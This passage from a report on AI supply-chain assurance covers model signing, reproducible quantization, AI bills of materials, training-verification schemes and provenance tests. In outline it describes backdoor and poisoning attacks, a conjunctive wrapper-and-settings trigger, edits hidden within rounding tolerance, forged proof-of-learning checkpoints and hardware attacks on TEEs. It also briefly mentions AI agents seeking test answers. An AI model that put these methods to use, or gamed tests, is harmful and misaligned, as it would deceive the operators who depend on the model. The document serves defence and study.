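Users are also less likely to be warned about a flaw in a model than about one in a software package. Free tools alert programmers when a package they use has a known flaw, but Nguyen and colleagues found no comparable system for models. Fine-tuning makes the problem harder because it changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a search for the hash of a bad base model will not find the models derived from it. The only record of the connection may be an optional field on a web page. If the fault is in the weights, as it was with PoisonGPT, there is no malicious code to find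 in any of these models.

No account of these cases describes an attacker reaching operational technology. The Ultralytics attackers wanted computing power, the LiteLLM attackers wanted keys to cloud services, and OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that plants are safe from these attacks, because a utility that caught someone using a stolen VPN password might not learn that it was stolen through a fake model on an engineer's laptop.

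The pump model is probably more exposed than the assistant in this respect, although it has fewer suppliers. Its provider builds it with open-source libraries and sends updates from its own server to a machine at level 3 of the plant's network. If someone published a harmful release of one of those libraries on the day the provider prepared the yearly update, the harmful code would reach the plant through a connection the utility had approved.

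## What do signatures and bills of materials prove?

The software company behind the assistant picked its model by a user name on a hub, and attackers have imitated, stolen and re-registered such names. A digital signature is harder to fake, because only the holder of a secret key can make one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard way to sign models. A valid signature shows who approved a set of files and that nobody has changed them since, but the files may have been unsafe when that person signed them.

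### Signing a model, step by step

Suppose the large developer signs the assistant's base model. The release is a folder with several large files of weights and some smaller ones, such as the settings, the vocabulary and the template that arranges a prompt. The developer runs a signing program, which works as follows:

1. It computes a hash of every file and writes the hashes next to the file names in a list called the manifest.
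2. It signs the manifest, so a single signature covers all the files.
3. It adds a certificate or key that shows who signed.
4. If the developer uses a public log, it records the signature there.
5. It saves all of this in one small file beside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

The developer can prove its identity with an ordinary secret key, a certificate from its own company or, according to the documentation of the tool *model-signing 1.1.1*, a hardware device that holds the key. It can also avoid long-lived keys by using Sigstore, a free signing service. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one from GitHub or Google. Sigstore checks the login and issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key. A public log then records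 the signature and the certificate. Anyone can add entries to this log, but nobody can remove them.

Before loading the model, the software company recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It then checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. If an intruder changes one weight in the third file from 0.0137 to 0.0138, whether these checks detect it depends on what else the intruder can change.

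| What the intruder does | File hashes | Signature | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the weight | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Also puts the new hash in the manifest | Pass | Fail | Not checked |
| Also signs the new manifest from their own account | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Signs it from the developer's stolen account instead | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Checking the signer works only if the company has told the program which account to expect. Anyone can open an account and make a valid signature, so a program that accepts any signer would load the altered model. In the last case, every check passes. The public log helps a little here because the thief's signature appears in it, and the developer may notice an entry it didn't make if someone there is watching the log.

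Hashing a large model takes long enough to put some users off. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They moved the work to the GPU and made it up to 269 times faster. They want companies to check a model every time they load it, since an insider can alter a file that was genuine when it arrived. For a first download, it is simpler to hash the model while it downloads. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%.

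### Checking inside an isolated plant

The pump model runs at level 3, on a network that may have no internet connection. Without one, a server can't search a public log. It can still check hashes and signatures, because the small file beside the model contains the data required. That file can include a signed receipt from the log, which shows that the log recorded the signature at the time, but not whether the developer reported its account stolen a week later.

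The utility has two practical ways around this. It can run the full check on a connected computer in its offices, record the model's hash, carry the model into the plant and check that the hash still matches. Or the pump model's provider can sign its updates with an ordinary key, and the utility can install the matching public key on the plant server. The OpenSSF format allows this, as well as a private copy of Sigstore, though few utilities would want to run one. A provider that uses an ordinary key has to protect it for years. If someone steals it, a technician has to replace the public key on every isolated server by hand.

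A utility could reasonably choose the ordinary key for the pump model, since it deals with only one provider and already has a contract with that provider.

### What passes with a valid signature

A backdoor that was in the model before signing passes every check. If the consultancy trained its model on poisoned engineering texts and then signed it, the signature would confirm that the software company had received that model unaltered, with the backdoor in it. SolarWinds' customers were in the same position when they checked the signature on Orion.

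A signature also doesn't cover files that the signer left out. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built an attack that uses two files around a model and doesn't change its weights. One is a wrapper, a short program that prepares the prompt and formats the answer, and the other is a settings file. The wrapper contains a harmless-looking piece of text, and the settings file contains two hashes. When the wrapper runs, it hashes that text with a secret key and also hashes its own code. If both results match the values in the settings file, the wrapper changes the model's answer. Someone who reads only the settings sees two meaningless strings, and the wrapper does nothing unusual without the right settings.

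The researchers tried this on 15 models, using harmless changes such as an added banner. On the five they studied most closely, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers. With signed weights but an unsigned wrapper and settings file, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. Signing the weights should not affect the wrapper, so the drop may come from how the researchers processed the answers. Scores on most ordinary tests moved by less than one percentage point, so a buyer who tested the model's accuracy would probably miss the change.

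The attack is less practical than it looks from these numbers. The secret key is not in the published files, so someone has to place it on the machine where the model runs, and an attacker with that much access has easier options. Even without the key, whoever writes the wrapper controls what the engineers read, and could change a pressure limit after the model had answered correctly. Arif and colleagues note that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack, which is true as long as the signer is honest. The OpenSSF format can cover every file in the folder, including the wrapper and settings if the developer puts them there.

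### Who signs and who checks

Some large companies now sign their models, but checking the signatures is much less common. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with the OpenSSF format, according to Kliukovkin, and HiddenLayer, a security company, says Google's Kaggle hub is adopting it too. Kliukovkin writes that enforcement when a model is downloaded "remains manual", so someone has to run the check or write it into their scripts. This fits the lack of such checks that Nguyen and colleagues found in public code.

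A signature check can miss a model because it runs before the model is downloaded. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, which can block a program from starting if it lacks an approved signature. Once the program starts, it downloads the model, often from an address whose contents can change. Red Hat ships a tool that adds a model check, but it only checks files already on the disk, and only for programs that someone has marked for checking. Kliukovkin proposes putting the check into the downloader of KServe, a popular program for running models on Kubernetes. He contributes to KServe and is arguing for his own design, which was still under review when he wrote.

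Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore, which spares people the work of guarding signing keys. The practitioners had trouble fitting it into their existing systems, and some had privacy concerns or met resistance in their organisations. The researchers recruited mostly through people close to signing projects, so the average company probably finds Sigstore harder to adopt. Still, Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures on ordinary software in its first 13 months, which suggests that signing itself is not what holds back checks on models.

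### The signed file is often not the one that runs

The assistant runs the hobbyist's quantized copy of the consultancy's version of the large developer's base model. This copy has different weights from the base model and therefore a different hash, so the software company can't verify it by checking the developer's signature. The hobbyist could sign the copy, but this would prove only that it came from the hobbyist. Someone who had added a backdoor during quantization could also sign the result.

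To find out whether the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare hashes, as in a reproducible build. Liu and Tsai (2026) tested how often this is possible in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and excluded two that contained no model file. For each of the remaining 198, they checked whether the publisher had made available the original weights, the version of the quantizing program, any calibration data, and the program's build environment, such as the compiler and processor type.

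None of the 198 recorded enough information to reproduce the files. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, and 19 model pages named the version of the program, but none fully described how it had been built, partly because GGUF has no field for that information. Reproducing the files might still be possible without it, so Liu and Tsai tried.

In rough outline, the quantization program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and stores a small whole number for each weight. If the scale is 0.02 and the stored number is 7, the model uses a weight of 0.14. The program tries many scales and keeps the one with the smallest error, so a tiny difference in rounding between environments can change which scale it keeps and therefore the stored numbers.

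Such differences arise even between processors that are working correctly, because some multiply and add in one step. For example, suppose two processors calculate 1.15 × 1.15 + 0.003 to two decimals. One that rounds after each step gets 1.32 for the product and 1.32 for the sum. One that rounds only at the end gets 1.3255, which becomes 1.33.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files, two from each of four repositories by the same publisher. They matched one using only what the model pages disclosed. They then supplied two settings that the pages omitted: whether the program combined multiplication and addition, and the precision of each part of the model, which they could read from the finished file. With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most servers, and five matched on arm64, the kind in recent Apple computers. Two files failed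 on arm64 only because blocks of zeros were stored in a different but equivalent way. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the program, which adapts itself to the machine that builds it, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

The calibration data was a separate problem. The publisher collects these statistics by running the model on sample text, and the program uses them to help decide which errors matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed the statistics for one model from the same text. None of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the publisher's, and using the new ones changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights). Others can therefore repeat the work only if the publisher supplies its calibration file.

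Most of these differences are easy to prevent in new files. Turning off the combined step made files in the tested formats identical on both kinds of processor, except for the zero blocks in an older release. It raised a standard measure of the model's errors by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, the main quantizing program did not turn the step off by default.

### Why the match has to be exact

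A verifier who accepts a nearly identical file could miss tampering. In one test, untampered copies made in two different environments differed in 0.22% of their weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Liu and Tsai calculated that an attacker could hide about two million small edits in a model with 1.5 billion weights, because a verifier who allowed for several possible environments would mistake them for rounding differences.

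The researchers changed only the numbers that represent one word in the model's vocabulary and kept each change small enough to pass their statistical checks. In two of three attempts, the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Any of these edits would change the model's hash, so an exact comparison would expose the tampering.

An exact match does not prove that a quantized model is safe. Earlier researchers made models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. Someone who quantizes such a model honestly still produces a harmful file, and anyone who repeats the work gets the same file. Liu and Tsai did not get this attack to work in a brief trial on a small model, but their method could not detect it even if it worked. The method also could not detect whether a publisher had chosen the calibration data to cause harm. Their reproductions covered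 only a few models, all quantized by the same publisher.

An easier option is for the software company to quantize the consultancy's model in-house, since this kind of quantization runs on an ordinary processor and needs no training. That would remove the hobbyist from the chain, and the company would know which settings it had used.

### A signed record for each step

Software engineers can record how a product was made in a format called in-toto. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the hashes of its inputs and outputs. For the assistant, the consultancy's statement would list the hashes of the base model it started from and the fine-tuned model it produced. The hobbyist's statement would list the fine-tuned model's hash as the input and the quantized file's hash as the output. If someone had swapped the model in storage between the two steps, the hobbyist's input hash would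 not match the consultancy's output hash.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how much a buyer can rely on such records. At its higher levels, the service that builds the software has to write and sign the record, so a developer can't simply make one up. Liu and Tsai point out that SLSA's format already has fields for the calibration file and the build settings. Nobody yet requires model publishers to fill them in.

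These records work well for quantization because someone else can repeat it. They are weaker for fine-tuning, which another company generally cannot repeat exactly. Even if the consultancy's statement is signed and its hashes all match, verifying that it used the data it named requires separate proof-of-training methods.

### What goes into an AI bill of materials

A bill of materials covers more of the product than a signature does, but in less depth. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, sets out 17 fields for any software. Nine describe the list, including its author and date, and eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer and hash. The list should also include each component's own components, and the author should issue a new list with every release. If a field is empty, the author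 should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of experts from the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a longer set for AI systems. The set has 50 elements in seven clusters. The table gives an invented, much shorter list for the utility's assistant.

| Cluster | What it records | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
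| Metadata | Who made the list, when, how and with which tool | The software company, after the build, 1 October 2026; signed |
| System | Components, data flows, inputs and outputs, intended use | Language model, embedding model, search index and filters; answers engineers' questions; sends no commands to equipment |
| Models | Name, version, producer, hash, licence, training, and which model it derives from | Hobbyist's quantized copy of the consultancy's model, itself derived from the developer's base model; hash of the quantized file |
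| Datasets | Origin, contents, hash, sensitivity, licence | Base model: web text, detailed sources withheld. Fine-tuning: engineering texts, titles unknown |
| Infrastructure | Software needed to run the system; a link to a hardware list | Program that runs the model; GPU driver version; no hardware list |
| Security | Protective measures, certificates, security contact, known flaws | Input and output filters; no certificate; link to the company's security page |
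| Performance | Security test results and operating figures | Tampering resistance not tested; available 99.5% of the time |

The model and dataset clusters are the main additions to an ordinary SBOM. They would let the utility search for everything derived from a particular base model. Performance figures from different companies may be hard to compare, because the G7 group lets each company choose its own tests.

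### A claim in a list and evidence for it

The utility could check only some of the entries in this list, though they all look equally reliable. If it has the model file, it could compute the hash itself. It could also ask a specialist to compare the assistant's weights with the base model's, which would support or undermine the claim that the assistant derives from that model. Tools that analyse finished programs can find software packages that the author forgot to list.

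The utility has only the consultancy's word for what the training data was. The model file doesn't list the titles of the engineering texts, and a hash of the dataset would not prove that anyone had trained on it. According to CISA, a signature on the list shows who wrote it and that nobody has altered it, but its accuracy and completeness need separate checks. If the assistant ran on a large developer's hosted model, the utility could not check the model's hash either, because it would not have the file.

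For each important entry in a bill of materials, the utility should ask what evidence supports it. A hash computed from the delivered file is much better evidence than the supplier's word, but what the supplier said is still worth recording. If it later turns out to be false, the utility can at least show what it was told.

### Is the list worth the trouble?

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) supports AI bills of materials but criticises the G7 version. Its elements are optional, so they don't set a minimum, and some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies would fill them in quite differently. Without agreement on what belongs in the list, companies may spend money collecting information that nobody uses. The paper suggests starting with a smaller set that companies can produce now, including names, versions, suppliers, licences and hashes.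 That seems sensible for a small software company, which could generate much of this information automatically.

Lists also go out of date. The software company might rebuild its search index every week, and a hosted service can change several times a day. CISA recommends a new list for each release, which is practical if a program writes it during the build. For hosted services, CISA acknowledges that so many lists could overwhelm both providers and customers, and suggests letting customers query the current version through an online interface instead.

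A list could also show attackers which outdated components to target. This is a fair concern for a utility, but it is a reason to restrict who sees the list. CISA allows such limits as long as customers can still get the list and load it into their security tools. Attackers can often identify common components by probing a product, but without the list the utility may have no way to learn what is inside.

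The most serious objection is that the important fields in a bill of materials will stay empty. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the data's origin will often be missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the field and mark it as withheld, hoping that customers will start to object. Few customers do so far, and Friedman and Leiserson describe the incentives for adoption as immature. As a first step, they propose that buyers require suppliers to keep an internal record of components and answer questions about it, even if the suppliers don't hand over a bill of materials. A single utility has little influence over a large developer, but it could put such a clause in its contract with the software company. Whether the law already requires a bill of materials depends on the country and the product.

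SBOMs should help most when something goes wrong. CISA says that organisations with SBOMs respond to new flaws significantly faster than those without, but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible for ordinary software. After the malicious LiteLLM release, a company with complete SBOMs could have searched them for the affected version in minutes, while one without them would have had to ask every supplier.

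The benefit is smaller for training data. With a complete list, the utility could conclude that an unlisted component is not in the product. It could not rule out a falsified collection of engineering texts this way, because the assistant's list shows only "titles unknown".

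## Can a developer's account of how a model was made be checked?

The consultancy could sign a false statement that it fine-tuned the assistant's model only on published engineering standards. Rerunning the training and comparing hashes is an unreliable test for language models, because the hashes usually differ even when the developer is honest. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that require less computation and allow for some variation. Some rely on records that the developer keeps during training, and others test the finished model from outside.

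### Why a second run gives different weights

Training consists largely of adding up long lists of numbers, and a computer rounds as it goes, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

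*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes what determines the order in which numbers are added. Developers split the work across many GPUs, and each GPU splits its share across many small processors, so changing the number of GPUs changes the partial sums. In some calculations, the processors add their results as they finish, so the order varies from run to run. The software may also time several versions of a calculation and choose the fastest, which can differ between runs. GPUs from different makers round intermediate results differently, so they can produce different results even when they add in the same order.

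Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit of one number soon spreads through the model. An auditor who repeats the training and gets a different hash therefore can't tell whether the developer lied or used other GPUs. This is why, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, the hash of a finished model doesn't show whether the described procedure produced it.

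### What exact repetition costs

Developers can avoid these differences if they accept slower training. Rhyner and colleagues got bit-for-bit identical results when they repeated a run on the same two GPUs, but a run on four GPUs gave a different result. *DASH* (2026) says deterministic training, in which every repeat gives identical weights, is increasingly standard in industry but can cut throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's own method recovers part of that loss. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, is deterministic from end to end.

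Related methods are also becoming more efficient. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one method for making a model's answers repeatable originally reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that engineers later cut the loss to about 34%. They then extended the method to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that often comes late in training.

An auditor usually has different hardware from the developer, which makes it harder to repeat the training exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They calculated at higher precision than the model needed and rounded the results, and the developer shared certain rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. Their largest model had 117 million weights. Rhyner reports that OPEN-1B, a later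 system that also works across hardware, takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training.

Rhyner's group trained a model with 8 billion weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got results that were identical to the bit. They used 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a computer can often add them without rounding, and an exact sum is the same in any order. Their software checks with little computation whether a result is certain to be exact, and recalculates the ones it can't confirm. Each training step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer with larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer with smaller ones. The comparison between AMD and NVIDIA GPUs covered only 200 steps, whereas a full training run has many thousands.

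Even if an auditor could repeat the training exactly, they would have to pay for the whole run again. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government that checked every model this way would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The auditor would also need the training data, which many developers keep secret.

The pump model is much easier to check. A small model can train in minutes on an ordinary processor, and its provider can fix the software versions, the random choices and the order of calculation. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could repeat the yearly retraining on the provider's records and compare hashes. The utility could ask for this check in its contract, and the check would probably cost less than a day of a technician's time. Matching hashes would show that the delivered model came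 from those records, but not that the records were accurate.

### Proof-of-learning and how to forge it

For larger models, an auditor can repeat only parts of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the developer save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) at regular intervals and record which training examples the model learned from between checkpoints. The developer also keeps the training settings and hashes or signatures of the data. To check the training between two checkpoints, the auditor loads the first, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the second. The weights won't match exactly, so the auditor accepts any result within a set distance.

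Jia's group mainly wanted to settle ownership disputes. Someone who steals a finished model has no checkpoints from its training, and the group argued that working backwards to invent them would take at least as much computing as training the model. The auditor could save effort by checking only the largest changes between checkpoints, since a forger would probably need some large changes to reach the stolen weights.

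Zhang and colleagues (2021) published attacks within months in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. The forger invents a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen model, then alters the training examples until they seem to produce each change. One version puts the false checkpoints so close together that every error falls within the auditor's tolerance.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that these attacks were weaker than they had appeared. They could not get one of them to work at all. The version with closely spaced checkpoints worked only if the auditor left many training steps between checkpoints and allowed a large error, and the auditor, not the forger, chooses those settings. But the group, which included several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, then built attacks that worked across different settings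 and needed a fraction of the computation.

They also found that a forger can exploit an audit that checks only the segments with the largest changes. For example, the forger can do some genuine training that produces unusually large changes, so that the auditor uses all the available checks on honest segments. Selecting segments at random avoids this problem.

The tolerance is harder to fix, because nobody has a good enough model of hardware noise to say exactly how much error an honest run can produce. If training were deterministic, the auditor could demand an exact match. Even then, a forger might be able to find another genuine path to the same final weights with less computation than training from scratch. Fang and colleagues know of no practical attack of that kind, but they conclude that nobody can yet prove it impossible.

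### Which data went into the model?

Proof-of-learning was meant to show that a developer did the work of training a model. The utility cares more about whether the developer used the data it named. Choi and colleagues set out to verify this even when a developer is willing to use any realistic amount of computing power to deceive the verifier.

The developer gives the auditor the training data, the code and the checkpoints. The starting weights and the order of the data must come from a random seed, which the developer computes from the hashes of all the training examples and one small number it chooses. Changing a single character of one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order, so the developer can't pick an order after the fact to make false data fit a finished model.

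The auditor then checks the developer's account against the model's predictions. Just after training on a passage, a language model predicts that passage unusually well, and the advantage fades as training continues. If the developer says the model was trained on certain documents between the seventh and eighth checkpoints, the eighth should predict them noticeably better than the seventh does. The auditor can test this on 1% of the data in each segment, which takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. If a segment looks suspicious, the auditor repeats the training for that segment.

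Choi and colleagues tried several ways of faking the account of how a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights was trained. They joined two different training runs, invented checkpoints between real ones, and left out data that the developer claimed to have used. The memory test exposed all of these. It can't detect extra data that the developer kept secret, because the auditor doesn't know which passages to test. In the experiments, secret data made the weights change more than usual during the segment of training that used it, and repeating that segment confirmed that something was wrong.

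The smallest secret addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a segment. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found were enough to plant a backdoor would make up less than 0.1% of one segment of Choi's GPT-2 run. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss small additions and can't yet detect backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training begins.

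If the developer collected poisoned data by accident, the declared dataset contains it, and the developer can honestly prove that it trained the model on that dataset. The proof is still useful, because an auditor's search for documents reported as bad works only if the declared list is complete.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a training run has N segments and the developer falsified m of them. The auditor repeats k segments chosen at random. Each choice misses the false segments with probability 1 − m/N, so the chance of catching at least one is about

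1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

If 10 of 10,000 segments are false and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of checking at least one false segment is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This formula assumes the auditor may choose the same segment twice, and the chance rises to about 65% if every choice is different. Rerunning 1,000 segments takes a tenth of the compute of the whole training run. To reach a 95% chance, the auditor would have to rerun about 2,600 segments, more than a quarter of the run.

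If only one segment is false, checking 1,000 segments finds it only 10% of the time. This matters for backdoors because Souly's 250 documents would fit into a single step of Choi's 18,000-step GPT-2 run, although putting them all in one step might weaken the backdoor. Random checks are much better at catching a developer who used a large undeclared source throughout training than one who slipped in a few hundred documents.

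The calculation assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. It also assumes that the developer hands over hashes of all its checkpoints before learning which segments the auditor will choose. Otherwise, the developer could repair those segments before the audit.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

In these schemes the auditor sees the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets the developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The auditor checks a short file and doesn't repeat any training.

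Producing such a proof for every training step is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition model. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps one after another would take about six months, and each step would take far longer for a language model. Liang and colleagues consider proving every step impractical for large language models with current techniques.

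Fine-tuning may be more feasible. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove only training with LoRA, the add-on form of fine-tuning. The process would look like this for the consultancy:

1. Before training, it publishes hashes of the base model and the training rules, and a fingerprint of the dataset.
2. At every step, it proves that the examples came from that dataset and that it updated the weights by those rules.
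3. It combines the proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes, which a customer can check on a laptop in under 200 milliseconds.

Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove in the smaller of two main configurations and 31.2 seconds in the larger. Proving training on a dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take about 15 hours in the smaller configuration. The proofs use whole numbers, so the method approximates some calculations, and the finished models were 2% to 3% worse on a standard measure of prediction. A consultancy could accept both the proving time and the poorer predictions. However, the preprint does not name its base model or give its size, so it is hard to judge whether the figures would hold for the assistant.

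The proof would still be valid if the consultancy had mislabelled the dataset, for example by describing a scraped web forum as published standards. An auditor would therefore have to look at the texts at least once and confirm that they match the published fingerprint.

To avoid the computation needed to prove training, Liang and colleagues prove a test result instead. The developer fixes the weights cryptographically, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well those exact weights did on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations they measured took 131 seconds to prove. A buyer of a secret model could use this to check that the developer didn't prepare a special version for the test. But the proof doesn't show how the developer made the model, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's questions happened to include the trigger.

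### Trusted hardware and the attacks of 2025

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program and signs a statement of which program ran. If the consultancy fine-tuned its model inside one, the chip could sign the hashes of the base model, the dataset, the training code and the finished weights. The customer would check the signature against the chip maker's key. This adds far less computing time than a zero-knowledge proof, because training runs at nearly normal speed. Akgül and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 6% when they ran their training and sampling software in a TEE, although most of the calculations ran outside it.

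The customer then has to trust the chip, and three attacks in 2025 made that harder. For *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues built a circuit board, costing about $50, that sits between a server's processor and its memory. It redirects the processor to memory locations that the attacker chooses, which breaks the protection of Intel's and AMD's TEEs. In *WireTap* (2025), researchers recorded the traffic on an older type of memory and extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its statements.

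*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) did the same with DDR5, the memory in current servers, for less than $1,000. These processors encrypt their memory, but the same value at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. The researchers recovered signing keys from processors with Intel's newest protections by watching for repeated patterns. Anyone with such a key can sign a statement that a training run took place inside a TEE when it didn't. NVIDIA's protected mode for GPUs relies on the processor beside the GPU, so the researchers could also make an unprotected GPU workload appear protected.

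All three attacks require someone to open the server and install hardware. Intel and AMD say their TEEs aren't designed to resist that, which is reasonable if the threat is a remote attacker. But the customer wants to check the developer's account, and a developer that trains a model in its own building can open the server whenever it likes. Attestation is more convincing if the developer rents the machine from a large cloud company, because the developer can't reach the hardware and the cloud company has little reason to help it lie.

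The methods also differ in the size of model on which researchers have tested them:

| Method | What the auditor does | Largest model in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition across hardware | Repeats the training and compares hashes | 8 billion weights, 200 steps |
| Proof-of-learning | Repeats selected segments | Image model, about 23 million weights |
| Proof of training data | Tests memory of 1% of the data; repeats suspicious segments | 1 billion weights |
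| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Checks a proof | Image model, about 10 million weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning | Checks a proof | Size not given |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | Chooses questions and checks a proof | 13 billion weights, main operations only |
| Training in a TEE | Checks a signature | Size not given in Akgül's test |

Some of these methods might work on the assistant's base model, but only if its developer kept the right records, because nobody can create an honest training log for a finished model. The consultancy's fine-tuning is a better candidate, because it is shorter and the software company could ask for proof before the next version.

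### Do two models share an ancestor?

Outsiders can test where a model came from even when the developer has kept no records or won't share them. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model resembles its base model in many small ways unrelated to what either was trained to do.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models were trained separately. Rearranging the neurons within a layer of a model, along with their connections, doesn't change its answers, so similar neurons should end up in the same positions in two separately trained models only by chance. The test measures how well two models match position by position, then shuffles the neurons of one of them many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the real order matches better than all of 99 shuffled versions, the chance of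 that happening with unrelated models is 1 in 100. An auditor who wants fewer false alarms can shuffle more times. The test correctly identified the related pairs among all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models.

A developer who wants to hide a model's origin could shuffle its neurons before releasing it. Zhu's group designed a second test to handle this. It first pairs neurons that respond alike across the two models, regardless of their position. The test doesn't give an exact error rate, but it still recognised related models after the group had retrained individual layers from scratch. The software company could run such a test because it can download both the consultancy's model and the base model the consultancy names.

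A tester who doesn't have two models' weights has to compare their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to both models and counts how often they choose the same next token. It compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models, because any two competent models will often agree. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the pairs the test identified as related were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. That is accurate enough to justify asking a supplier about a model's origin, but hardly enough to accuse the supplier of lying. Heavy further training would presumably make a derived model harder to recognise, since the test depends on how much it still behaves like its parent.

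### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

At the end of June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights vary within each layer of the two models, then compared the models' patterns across all layers. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match.

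Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied this the same week. It said it had not made the model by further training another company's model, and that the design had important innovations. It also said its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used.

The 0.927 correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model has only a few dozen layers, and separately trained models with similar designs may well vary from layer to layer in similar ways. The comparison also has no known rate of false alarms, unlike the shuffling test. Huawei's denial is hard to check because it came without training records. Checkpoints from the first days of training would have been much more informative, since a model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while one derived from Qwen starts with Qwen's. Huawei could have shown these checkpoints to an independent auditor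 without publishing its data.

If Pangu did come from Qwen, a backdoor or an error later found in Qwen might also be in Pangu. An operator that had chosen Pangu could not learn of that risk from a bill of materials that listed Huawei as the only developer.

### Is the hosted model the one on the label?

If the software company rented a model instead of downloading one, it would also need to consider whether the service runs the model it names. A provider can save money by quietly using a smaller or more heavily quantized version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for open-weight models. The tester runs the original weights on a trusted machine, sends the same prompts to the service, and checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

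With about 10 answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Quantization or a mistake in the settings could also cause such differences, so the result doesn't show that the companies were cheating, but their customers were still getting something other than the model Meta had released.

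A provider that wants to deceive its customers can make detection much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based on answers alone have trouble detecting when a provider quantizes the model or substitutes another one for only some requests. If the provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the average difference in answers is a tenth of what it would be if every request went there, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. Cai and colleagues suggest running the service in a TEE that signs a statement of which model it has loaded. But the provider or its cloud company has physical access to those machines, so the attacks of 2025 apply here too.

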